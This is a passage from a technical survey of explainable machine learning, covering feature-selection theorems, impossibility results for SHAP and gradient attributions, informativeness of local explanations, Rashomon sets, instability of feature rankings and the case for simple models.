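Dinh and Ho assume that some setting of the network's weights reproduces m exactly and that the features have a positive, continuous density on a bounded open region. They also assume that the units are analytic, meaning a power series describes them near every point. This includes sigmoid units but excludes units that return either their input or zero.

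Many settings of the weights reproduce m, and the proof does not require the weights to be identifiable. Every setting that reproduces m must give nonzero weights to all the relevant features. Setting the weights of the irrelevant features to zero leaves m unchanged, so the penalty favours doing so. Analyticity and full support ensure that if a network matches m on the data distribution, it matches m everywhere in the region. Dinh and Ho then use an inequality for analytic functions to show that a network with nearly the lowest error must have weights close to a setting that reproduces m.

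Dinh and Ho simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 cases, with 10 relevant features out of 50 and a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. The full procedure found exactly the right features in 63 runs. The first step alone never did, because it kept irrelevant ones. The full procedure's errors came mostly from dropping relevant features. The theory is of limited use for setting the second penalty, because the required rate depends on a constant that is proved to exist but whose value is not given. Dinh and Ho chose the penalties by test error.

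In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) select features without training a network. If the features are independent standard normals, applying Stein's lemma twice shows that the average second derivative of m with respect to xⱼ and xₖ equals the average of YXⱼXₖ when j ≠ k, and of Y(Xⱼ² − 1) when j = k. Their method estimates the matrix of these averages and selects the features with large entries in its leading eigenvectors. For m(x) = x₁x₂, the matrix is nonzero only in the two entries that pair x₁ with x₂, so the method selects both features. For other feature distributions the formula changes, and the analyst has to know or estimate how the log density varies.

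Du, Li and colleagues prove consistent selection for networks whose units return either their input or zero, and extend the result to Hölder functions, a broad class that includes all Lipschitz ones. The basic method needs a sample of order p². For Gaussian features, screening the features first reduces this to order s log p, where s is the number of relevant features. The theorem for networks requires a matrix of average second derivatives to be invertible. This excludes some simple functions, such as m(x) = x₁, whose second derivatives are all zero, so the matrix gives no information about the feature. Du, Li and colleagues verify the condition for networks with one hidden layer but leave explicit conditions for deeper ones to future work. The method is never applied to a trained network, so its result concerns m and does not show which features a deployed model uses.

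The networks that people most want to explain are far from meeting these conditions. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so assuming a positive density throughout an open region is unrealistic. The input to a language model is a sequence of discrete tokens, which has no such density. Dinh and Ho also hold the network's size fixed as the sample grows, and their theorem describes the weights that minimise the penalised loss, which ordinary training may not find. The selection theorems are closest to practice for tables of continuous measurements, where an analyst can check the correlations between features and choose a network of moderate size.

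## When an attribution tells the user anything about the model

A rejected loan applicant who receives a correct attribution will want to use it to predict how the bank's model would respond to a change, such as a smaller debt. That prediction concerns inputs other than the one the attribution explains. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when the user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, such predictions based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing.

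### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a small increase in feature j would raise or lower the prediction. The applicant applies some rule to the attributions, such as taking a positive number to mean "raise". Bilodeau and colleagues treat any such rule as a statistical test. Its sensitivity is the chance of answering "raise" when that is true, and its specificity is the chance of answering "lower" when that is true, each in the worst case over the model class. Ignoring the attributions and answering "raise" with probability p gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1.

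The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a sum above 1 under three premises:

- The model class is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the case with freely chosen values further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The baseline distribution (for SHAP, the population) has some of its mass outside that neighbourhood.
- The attribution is complete. It is also linear, so in an additive model each feature gets the attribution of its own component.

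A model with one feature is enough to show the construction. Completeness makes the attribution f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from the baseline. Let q be the share of the baseline outside the neighbourhood, and let f equal a constant c there. The attribution is then

f(x) − (contribution to the average from inside the neighbourhood) − qc.

For any number A, some value of c makes the attribution equal A, however f behaves near x. A continuous model also has a ramp between the two regions, but this only changes the required c. So for every A there is a model that rises near x and another that falls, both with attribution A. If the user answers "raise" with probability r on seeing A, the sensitivity of their rule is at most r and its specificity is at most 1 − r. In an additive model, adjusting each component in the same way gives both models the same full list of attributions, so seeing the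 other features' attributions doesn't help.

The construction may need extreme outputs. If only 1% of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, changing the attribution by 1 requires changing c by 100, which is impossible for a model that outputs probabilities.

Gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a nonzero gradient gives the right direction in a small enough neighbourhood. But how small it must be depends on the model, so an applicant cannot tell from the gradient alone whether a change of £1,000 is small enough.

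### A quadratic model

Attribution and slope can also have opposite signs in ordinary models. For f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the prediction is a − 1 and the average prediction over the baseline is 0.75a. The attribution is the difference, 0.25a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. At a = 1 the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is +1. Both are correct, because the prediction of 0 is below the baseline average of 0.75 but increases with x at that point.

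The signs disagree whenever a lies between ½ and 4, which happens about 31% of the time if a has a standard normal distribution. Their agreement in the other 69% is no evidence that the sign of the attribution is useful, because the attribution is negative for practically every draw and always answering "lower" would do just as well.

The size of the attribution is more useful. A user who knows that the model has the form ax² − x can use the attribution to solve for a, and the slope is 8 times the attribution plus 7. For an attribution of −0.75, this gives the correct slope of 1. If the average square of the baseline were 1 instead, the attribution would be −1 for every a, so the user could not recover the slope.

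### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead users of ordinarily trained models. A rule for interpreting attributions could be right for nearly all such models and still have no guarantee over the whole class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions on trained networks. One task was to determine which way to move a feature to get a better outcome (recourse). Another was to infer whether the prediction depends on a feature that should not matter (spurious feature detection).

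SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing on tabular and image data sets, so their failures are not limited to functions built for a proof. The experiments do not cover language models and are now a few years old. Bilodeau and colleagues first released the paper in December 2022 and published it in a journal in January 2024.

### What an explanation rules out

In the quadratic example, the attribution determined the slope only because the user knew the form of the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, version of 30 November 2026) bases a general theory for tabular data on this dependence. The paper represents the user's background knowledge as a class of possible models, such as all decision trees of depth 3. The prediction at x₀ narrows this class to the models that give the same prediction there, and the explanation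 narrows it further to those that would also receive the same explanation.

The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of n other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions on the sample that was possible given the prediction alone. A method is informative for a class of models if this holds for every model in the class and almost every x₀ once n is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if this almost never holds for any n.

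This requirement is stronger than faithfulness, because an explanation that repeats the prediction is faithful but rules out nothing. It is also stronger than ruling out some models. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a zero gradient at x₀ excludes only trees with a cut exactly through x₀. Moving such a cut very slightly changes no prediction on a finite sample, so the gradient is uninformative.

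Günther and colleagues prove the following results, assuming that the inputs have a positive density and, for the results on gradients, that the inputs lie in a bounded region.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; all polynomials | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
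| Interventional SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of bounded depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of bounded depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of bounded depth; Lipschitz functions, if the user also gets the score |
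| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

### Why one gradient can be uninformative

Let f be the model and g any differentiable function with the same prediction at x₀. With probability one, none of the n sampled inputs is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can change g inside this ball so that it equals f near x₀ and joins smoothly to the original g before the edge. The new function has the same gradient as f at x₀ and the same predictions as g on the whole sample. Since g was arbitrary, knowing the gradient at x₀ doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions on the sample.

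This can happen even when the size of the slope is limited. In that case, the proof adds a low, rapid wave to g near x₀ instead of replacing g. The wave, similar to the earlier (1/n) sin(nx), changes the slope at one point while hardly changing the predictions. Limiting how fast the slope can change does prevent the problem. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the prediction after a move of size t differs from the straight-line forecast by at most βt²/2. With a slope of 1 and β = 2, any move of less than 1 changes the prediction in the direction the slope indicates. This range is exact for f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, because lowering x by a full unit returns the prediction to its starting value of 0.

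### SHAP for deep and shallow trees

An interventional SHAP explanation depends on more of the input space than a gradient does, but it can still fail to reveal how a deep tree behaves. The value function keeps the values of the known features from the case x₀, and when no features are known it equals the model's average prediction. The attributions at x₀ therefore depend only on that average and on the model's predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs.

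The proof puts a tiny box around each sampled input and sets the prediction there to any desired value. This may change the model's average prediction, so the proof adjusts the predictions in another box to restore it. Neither step changes the predictions for inputs that share a value with x₀, so the attributions stay the same. A tree of unlimited depth can make all these boxes.

In an additive model, SHAP recovers each component's centred value at x₀ exactly. If the components can be arbitrarily deep trees, that value does not restrict a component's shape elsewhere. A plot of attributions for many cases shows the component only at the feature values those cases have.

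Limiting a tree's depth changes the result, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose the feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the tree makes at most one cut and predicts values between −1 and 1. At x₀ = 0.2, the prediction is 0 and the attribution is −0.5, so the average prediction is 0.5. The box containing x₀ predicts 0, so the other box's prediction times its share of the cases must equal 0.5. Its prediction is at most 1, so it holds at least half of the cases. Only 20% of cases lie to the left of x₀, so this box must be on the right and hold at most 80% of them. Its prediction is therefore at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The attribution thus tells the user that the prediction at 0.9 is between 0.625 and 1. Without it, that prediction could be anything from −1 to 1.

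The general proof is similar. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ final boxes. Some samples use all of them, so the tree cannot be adjusted to match the average that the attributions imply.

This guarantee is weak for large K. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million boxes, and the proof needs a sample that uses them all. A forest is equivalent to one much deeper tree, built by growing each tree from the final boxes of the one before. For 500 trees of depth 10, the combined tree could have depth 5,000. The bounded-depth theorem formally applies to this tree, but it gives an analyst no usable conclusion about the forest's predictions.

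### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor explains a classification with a rule that the case satisfies, such as "income below £20,000 and more than three missed payments". The rule describes a box in the input space. The rule's precision is the share of cases in the box that the model puts in the same class as the explained case.

If an anchor's precision is 100%, the user knows the classification throughout the box, apart from exceptions with probability zero. This is informative however complex the model is. If the precision is 95%, the 5% of exceptions can be anywhere in the box. A deep tree can produce any pattern of classifications on the sample by making tiny exceptions around individual inputs, and can keep the precision at exactly 95% by adding or removing exceptions elsewhere, so the anchor doesn't rule out any pattern.

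A counterfactual explanation is another input that the model classifies differently, such as the same application with £5,000 more income. If it is the nearest such input, the user learns that the model gives the original classification to every input in a ball around the case. Practical software usually relies on a search that is not guaranteed to find the nearest one. A counterfactual that may not be the nearest establishes the classification only at a single point. A complex model may return to the original classification a tiny distance away, so an applicant with £5,100 more income could still be rejected.

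If the bank also reports the model's score at the counterfactual, a Lipschitz bound extends the conclusion to nearby inputs. Suppose a positive score means approval, the score at the counterfactual is 0.3, and scores change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then every input less than 0.15 from the counterfactual is also approved.

### How strict the definition is

The 95% anchor is useful even though it is not informative in this sense. If the next applicant is drawn at random from the cases in the box, the model will give them the stated classification with probability 0.95. But Günther and colleagues count only patterns that the explanation makes impossible, and 100 exceptions in a row are only very improbable. They leave a version based on high probability to future work. That version would be more relevant to someone who has to decide about typical cases, while certainty matters more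 to an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model would do in one particular case.

The definition is also lenient because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts predictions only in a tiny neighbourhood, as long as that neighbourhood has positive probability. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

### Many explanations instead of one

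Analysts often collect explanations for hundreds of cases, hoping to learn how the model works overall. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap. The proofs modify the model only in small regions around the explained cases or the sampled inputs, and a rich model class allows any finite number of these changes.

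Attributions can mislead even when they are computed for every real case. Analysts commonly drop features whose average absolute SHAP value is low. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on a ring-shaped region for which one feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point, although the function clearly depends on that feature on the ring.

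A smaller example has just four equally likely cases. The table gives the model's prediction for each combination of features.

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | −7 (no data) | 7 (no data) | 0 |

For the case (0, 0), the prediction is 1 and the average over the data is 0. If only X₁ is known, the value function draws x₂ from the population, where it equals 0 three quarters of the time, and gives ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−7) = −1. If only X₂ is known, it gives 0. The attribution of X₁ is therefore

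½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0,

and X₂ gets the full credit of 1. The same calculation gives X₁ zero in the other three cases. Yet on real data the prediction depends only on X₁. An analyst who dropped X₁ because of its low average would lose all the information that the model uses.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose averaging absolute SHAP values over the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take separately. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's predictions there do not depend on that feature. In the small example, X₁'s attribution is −4 at (0, 1) and 4 at (1, 1). Each combination has probability 1/16 when the features vary independently, so the average absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5.

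In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values and averaging them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a small average for a feature then limits the effect of removing it. Their result applies to the output of KernelSHAP even if KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley values badly. This is consistent with the negative theorem for many explanations, because the guarantee comes from an average over the whole extended distribution, not from what a finite list of attributions rules out. A large average is harder to interpret, since the model may depend on the feature only at combinations of feature values that never occur.

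SHAP and LIME query the model at artificial inputs, so a developer can manipulate their explanations without changing the model's predictions on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites demonstrations in which these explanations concealed discriminatory behaviour.

### Smoothness and local stability

Attributions can mislead even when the model is smooth. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) starts from a model of two independent yes-or-no features. In one version, the model predicts −5 at (0, 0), 3 at (0, 1) and 1 whenever x₁ = 1. At (1, 1), SHAP scores X₁ at 0 and X₂ at 1, but changing x₁ alone would raise the prediction from 1 to 3, while changing x₂ alone would have no effect. The data cover every combination, so missing support doesn't explain the misleading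 scores. X₁ scores 0 because learning x₁ first raises the expected prediction by 1, learning it second lowers it by 1, and SHAP averages the two changes.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that such cases also exist among regression models that are Lipschitz or differentiable any number of times. They conclude that the scores themselves are unsatisfactory. The evidence seems to better support the narrower conclusion that SHAP computes its average correctly, but a score of zero does not mean that the feature has no influence on the prediction.

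Bilodeau and colleagues show that a Lipschitz bound also doesn't exempt SHAP or Integrated Gradients from the impossibility theorem. Suppose the case is x = 1, the baseline is the single point 0, and no slope may exceed 1 in size. One model can equal 0 at both points and rise with slope 1 between 0.75 and 1.25, while its mirror image falls with slope 1 there. Both satisfy the bound and have an attribution of zero, so the attribution doesn't tell the user whether the model rises or falls near x = 1. The bound does make an attribution of 1 informative, because that value is possible only if the model rises with slope 1 all the way from 0 to 1.

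For gradients, the provider of the explanation can guarantee local stability instead of restricting the whole model class. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, within a stated radius of x₀, it changes by at most a stated multiple of the distance between inputs. Stating this radius and multiple makes the gradient informative even for the class of functions with bounded slopes, where the gradient alone is uninformative. The guarantee has to come from an analysis of the model. Computing gradients at a few hundred neighbouring points cannot establish it, because the slope may change sharply between them.

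### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. In the quadratic example with a = 1, a user who wants to know what happens when x rises from 1 to 1.1 can compute that f rises from 0 to 0.11. The attribution of −0.75 suggests that f would fall.

Questions about a range of changes require more queries. A bank might want to know what share of realistic small changes to an application would leave its decision the same. It can draw such changes at random and count how many do. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 queries estimate the share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 estimate it to within 0.01. These numbers do not depend on the number of features or the complexity of the model. The impossibility results do not apply to this method because it estimates the share directly and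 tolerates rare exceptions.

Direct queries require access to the model, which a rejected applicant rarely has, although the bank could run them on the applicant's behalf. Somebody also has to decide which changes are realistic. With thousands of features, an analyst may not know which queries to run, and attributions can suggest where to start. Günther and colleagues accept this exploratory use, in which an occasional wrong suggestion does little harm.

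## Equally accurate models with different explanations

Suppose a bank retrains its loan model on the same records. The test error stays the same, but the main reason for rejecting an applicant changes from salary to bonus. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, simulated this situation with 10,000 loan applications, five correlated income features and 25 boosted-tree models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used. Each explanation could still correctly describe its own model.

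### The Rashomon set

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set of a model class as

R(ε) = all models f in the class with error(f) ≤ error(reference model) + ε.

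Here the error is the expected loss, ε is a small tolerance, and the reference may be a model already in use.

Correlation between features enlarges this set. In the running example, Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ has correlation 0.9 with X₁. If the noise has variance 1, the best model, x₁, has a mean squared error of 1. The model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has an error of 1.05, so it is in the set when the tolerance is 0.05. If the features were uncorrelated, its error would be 1.5.

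Limited data have a similar effect. Analysts see only estimated errors, so models whose true errors differ by less than the sampling error look equally good. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes this cause, which better data can reduce, from randomness in the outcome itself, which more data cannot remove.

Under squared error, noise adds the same amount to every model's expected error, so it does not change which models are within a fixed ε of the best. But if the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest error, more models fall within it as noise increases. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another mechanism, which works through analysts' choice of model class. Noise makes flexible models do worse on test data, so analysts switch to a simpler class, and a larger share of the models in that class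 perform about equally well.

A training run returns only one of the good models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Which one it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. Even if a pipeline always returns the same model, other models may be equally good. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, all 50 runs gave identical rankings, but the other good models remained just as accurate.

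### Disagreement between models and between methods

Two explanations can differ because they describe different models or because they measure different things in the same model. The table shows both kinds of disagreement for a case at (2, 2) in the running example.

| Model | Interventional Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (2, 0) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

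Each column compares two models, and each row compares two methods. The conditional values differ little between the two models because similar predictions keep them close on average, but similar predictions do not ensure this for interventional values when features are strongly dependent. The choice of estimand therefore affects how much an explanation can change after retraining.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, separated the two kinds of disagreement by applying SHAP and LIME to the same models. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those with a mean squared error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. SHAP ranked different features first for two models on the same case in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. For LIME, the figures were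 3% and less than 1%. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether the models agreed more under LIME because one feature truly dominates or because LIME hides differences between them.

Spieker and colleagues also shifted feature values to check whether the models' sensitivities differed as SHAP suggested. The sensitivities did not differ that way in 76% of the disagreements on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. They conclude that such disagreements often come from the explanation method. But this check cannot establish that SHAP was wrong, because an attribution and a model's response to a shift are different quantities.

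### The range of importance over good models

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by the ratio

MR(f) = error of f after shuffling the feature / ordinary error of f.

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set, from

MCR₋(ε) = min MR(f) to MCR₊(ε) = max MR(f), over all f in R(ε).

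For linear models in the running example with ε = 0.05, reliance ranges from about 1.5 to 5.1 for X₁ and from about 0.98 to 1.43 for X₂. Every good model relies on X₁, but some do not rely on X₂. The highest reliance on X₁ comes from 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, whose negative second coefficient offsets its large first one. When ε reaches 0.19, the total Sobol index of X₁, the set also includes 0.9x₂, and the lower end of the range for X₁ falls to 1.

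In practice, the analyst computes the range over models with a low error in the sample. Fisher and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true upper end is no higher than the sample version computed with the larger tolerance

ε + 2B√(log(3/δ)/(2n)),

plus a second error term that also vanishes as n grows. B is the largest possible difference between the losses of a good model and the reference model on one case. A matching result covers the lower end. These bounds show that the sample range is unlikely to be much too narrow. Showing that it is not much too wide requires a limit on the complexity of the class, since otherwise overfitted models could look good in the sample.

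With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the tolerance increases by 0.09, almost twice the example's tolerance of 0.05. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting intervals impractically wide, so they estimate the range from the sample and use the bootstrap (resampling the data with replacement) to assess how much that estimate varies.

The range includes a feature's importance to the regression function m only if some good model in the class relies on the feature as much as m does. Fisher and colleagues made a similar assumption when they studied COMPAS, software for rating defendants. They could not query it, so they fitted models that predicted its scores and computed the range for race and sex. They concluded that neither these features nor their unmeasured proxies were likely to be the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which nobody can check without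 access to COMPAS.

Computing the range is practical for linear and kernel regression, but the paper describes it as an open problem for neural networks.

### Adding resampling

The set of good models can change greatly from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a data set of 124 cases and listed all the good sparse decision trees for each. The number of trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. On one sample, a feature's importance, measured as a difference in error, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, which suggests that a model can be good without using it. On another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model must use it.

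Their alternative is a distribution. For feature j and any number k,

RIDⱼ(k) = average over bootstrap samples of the share of good models whose score for j is at most k.

If 50% of the good models score at most zero on one sample and 10% do on another, the average proportion across the two samples is 30%. Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has.

Donnelly and colleagues prove that 738 bootstrap samples estimate this value to within 0.05 with 95% probability, for any chosen k. This guarantee covers only the error from using a finite number of bootstrap samples. A second theorem connects the distribution to the true data-generating process, but it assumes that if the good models' losses become distributed like those of the true model, their importance scores do too. They argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models. The assumption fails in the hardest cases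 of non-identifiability, such as when two features are exact copies, because a model that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂ then have identical losses but opposite importance scores.

In simulations, the method separated relevant from irrelevant features, and intervals from one training sample contained about 95% of the true model's importance scores on new data sets. Donnelly and colleagues then analysed 14,614 HIV-infected cells from only two donors to find genes that predict a high viral load. One gene, LINC00486, had positive importance in 78.4% of the distribution, the highest share of any gene. Its model class reliance range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so the range alone would rarely have singled it out. The 78.4% depends on which trees the class contains and weights them equally, so it is not the probability that the gene matters.

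### When important variables are missing

Resampling cannot correct for a variable that nobody recorded. Donnelly and colleagues extended Rashomon sets to this problem in *Doctor Rashomon*, first circulated in October 2025. Suppose credit records omit income. At any fixed income, the true regression function depends only on the recorded features. If all these functions belong to the model class and have an expected error of at most E over the whole population, the set of models with error at most E contains them. The range of a feature's importance over this set then includes its importance to each of those functions.

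The distribution of the recorded features may also change with income, so the final interval for a feature is

lowest score − α − τ to highest score + α + τ.

Here α allows for sampling error in the scores, and τ limits how much the feature's importance can differ between people with a given income and everyone else. The analyst must also raise the error threshold to allow for sampling error and for the penalties that tree-search programs place on large trees. In tests on four real data sets with simulated outcomes, the intervals met their 80% coverage target. But these tests used the true values of E and τ, which an analyst would have to guess.

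In a set of real credit records, every good model relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best tree misclassified 29% of cases. Raising the allowed error to 32% admitted a model that did not use the score, even with τ = 0. A moderate amount of missing information could therefore change how important the score appears.

### Why one ranking cannot suit every good model

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model under consideration. It ranks every pair if it allows no ties, a property they call "complete", which is unrelated to complete attribution.

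Suppose salary scores above bonus in one good model and below it in another. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them first, say salary. If the ranking is stable, it also puts salary first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if it puts bonus first. So no ranking can order every pair, be stable, and be faithful to both models.

This proof assumes nothing about trees, correlation or how the scores were produced, but it requires two models that rank two features in opposite orders. Such models exist if swapping the two features leaves the data distribution unchanged and the model class contains a version of each model with those features swapped. Any model that scores the two features differently then has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks them the other way round.

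The result matters less to someone who needs an explanation for only one purpose. A rejected applicant can do without stability, and a biologist can do without faithfulness to each fitted model.

Caraker and colleagues also derive how unequal the scores of correlated features should be, but these bounds rest on further axioms. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose a group of features has pairwise correlation ρ. The axioms state that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of cuts. Over T trees, the feature cut first receives T/(2 − ρ²) cuts, and each of the others receives (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). The ratio of their scores is then

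1/(1 − ρ²),

which is 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. In the paper's own experiments at that correlation, the ratio of cuts was 2.0 for trees with a single cut, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. At ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.1, but trees of depth 6 had a ratio of 1.65. Caraker and colleagues describe such bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. They verified the derivations with the proof checker Lean, which establishes that the bounds follow from the axioms but not that real trees satisfy them. They also argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 in a random forest with many trees, because each tree grows independently.

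### How often rankings change

To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

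The survey counts a data set as unstable if it has a single unstable pair of features, even if neither feature matters much, so it does not show that the most important feature changed in 68% of data sets. Data sets with more features also have more pairs that could qualify. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because 20 models may be too few to reveal every unstable pair. Their paper gives the survey's power as 60% in one place and 32% in another. But the true share could also be lower than 68%, because checking many pairs makes it more likely that one crosses the threshold by chance.

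Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In records from the lender Lending Club, three groups of correlated features kept the same order because their importance differed clearly. In breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and each ranked above the other in about half of 50 models.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of many independently trained models. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. The breast cancer pair still changed order 29.8% of the time.

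Averaging scores across models cannot meaningfully rank interchangeable features. Their average scores approach the same value, so they should be reported as tied. The average also may not describe any deployed model. If one model's output is x₁ and another's is x₂, the two features have equal average scores, although each model uses only one of them. An applicant whose bank uses the first model would wrongly conclude from the average that x₂ affected the decision.

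A bank that explains single predictions with Shapley values could avoid the second drawback by deploying the average of the models. Because Shapley values are linear, the average of the models' attributions is exactly the attribution for their average prediction. This does not hold for the global scores that Caraker and colleagues average, because those scores use absolute values.

Averaging over seeds removes only the variation caused by the seeds. A different model class or training method could converge to a different average. Breiman suggested combining many good models, but Fisher and colleagues similarly point out that there may also be many good combinations.

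### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin is more optimistic about the Rashomon effect, arguing that if many models predict equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to read, so nobody needs a black box or a post-hoc explanation of one. Rudin's simple models fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and include carefully optimised decision trees and additive models.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives the mathematical argument. Suppose that every function in a complex class is within distance d of some simple function. If the Rashomon set contains every function within d of one complex model, it must contain a simple function too. The argument therefore works only if the Rashomon set is large and the simple class approximates the complex one well.

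Rudin's practical evidence comes from noisy tabular data. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression in a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, commenting on Breiman's 2001 essay, reported that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this the norm, though Breiman thought it was an exception. Breiman's own results partly support Rudin, since replacing a single tree with a forest barely reduced the error on the diabetes data.

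An analyst can test the claim on a given problem by fitting a good simple model and comparing its test error with the complex model's. If the errors match, a bank can deploy the simple model and show applicants the actual calculation. A biologist still would not know which features generated the data, because equally accurate simple models can also rely on different features. Donnelly and colleagues listed only sparse trees, and found more than ten thousand good ones for one sample.

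Rudin does not extend the argument to images and language, where complex networks dominate. She calls these problems "non-noisy" because the input determines the label. For example, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. With little noise, small gains in accuracy are real and measurable, and a simple model may not achieve them. Breiman's letter-recognition task is also of this kind, and the forest's error rate on it was almost three quarters lower than a single tree's.

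Language is a less clear case. Many sentences can continue in several ways, so predicting the next word is noisy even for a perfect model, yet large networks do it far better than small ones. Noise alone therefore does not guarantee that an equally accurate simple model exists. The argument also requires a class of readable models that approximates the networks well, and this condition appears to fail for language because no such class is known.

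Networks for such tasks can still give different explanations after retraining. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of sentences, using five random seeds. They ranked words by attention, the weights the network uses to combine information from different words. The order changed between seeds for 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring words, and training three times as long did not change this figure. Caraker and colleagues present this only as preliminary evidence, because attention weights are not Shapley values and the test used few sentences.

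## Whether a network's internal explanation is unique

Recording a network's internal activations can rule out explanations that fit all of its outputs. Two of the earlier networks computed the distance between x₁ and x₂ with different hidden units but gave the same output for every input. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the second unit outputs 0 in one network and 1.5 in the other, so a single recording distinguishes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares recording activations to brain imaging, which researchers adopted partly because too many theories of the mind fitted the behavioural evidence.

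An analyst with access to a network can read every weight and change any activation, but a list of a billion weights is not a usable explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, therefore look for a simpler algorithm that describes the computation and for the parts of the network that carry it out. Simplifying discards detail, so several descriptions may pass every test even when the analyst knows the whole network.

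### Circuits and interchange interventions

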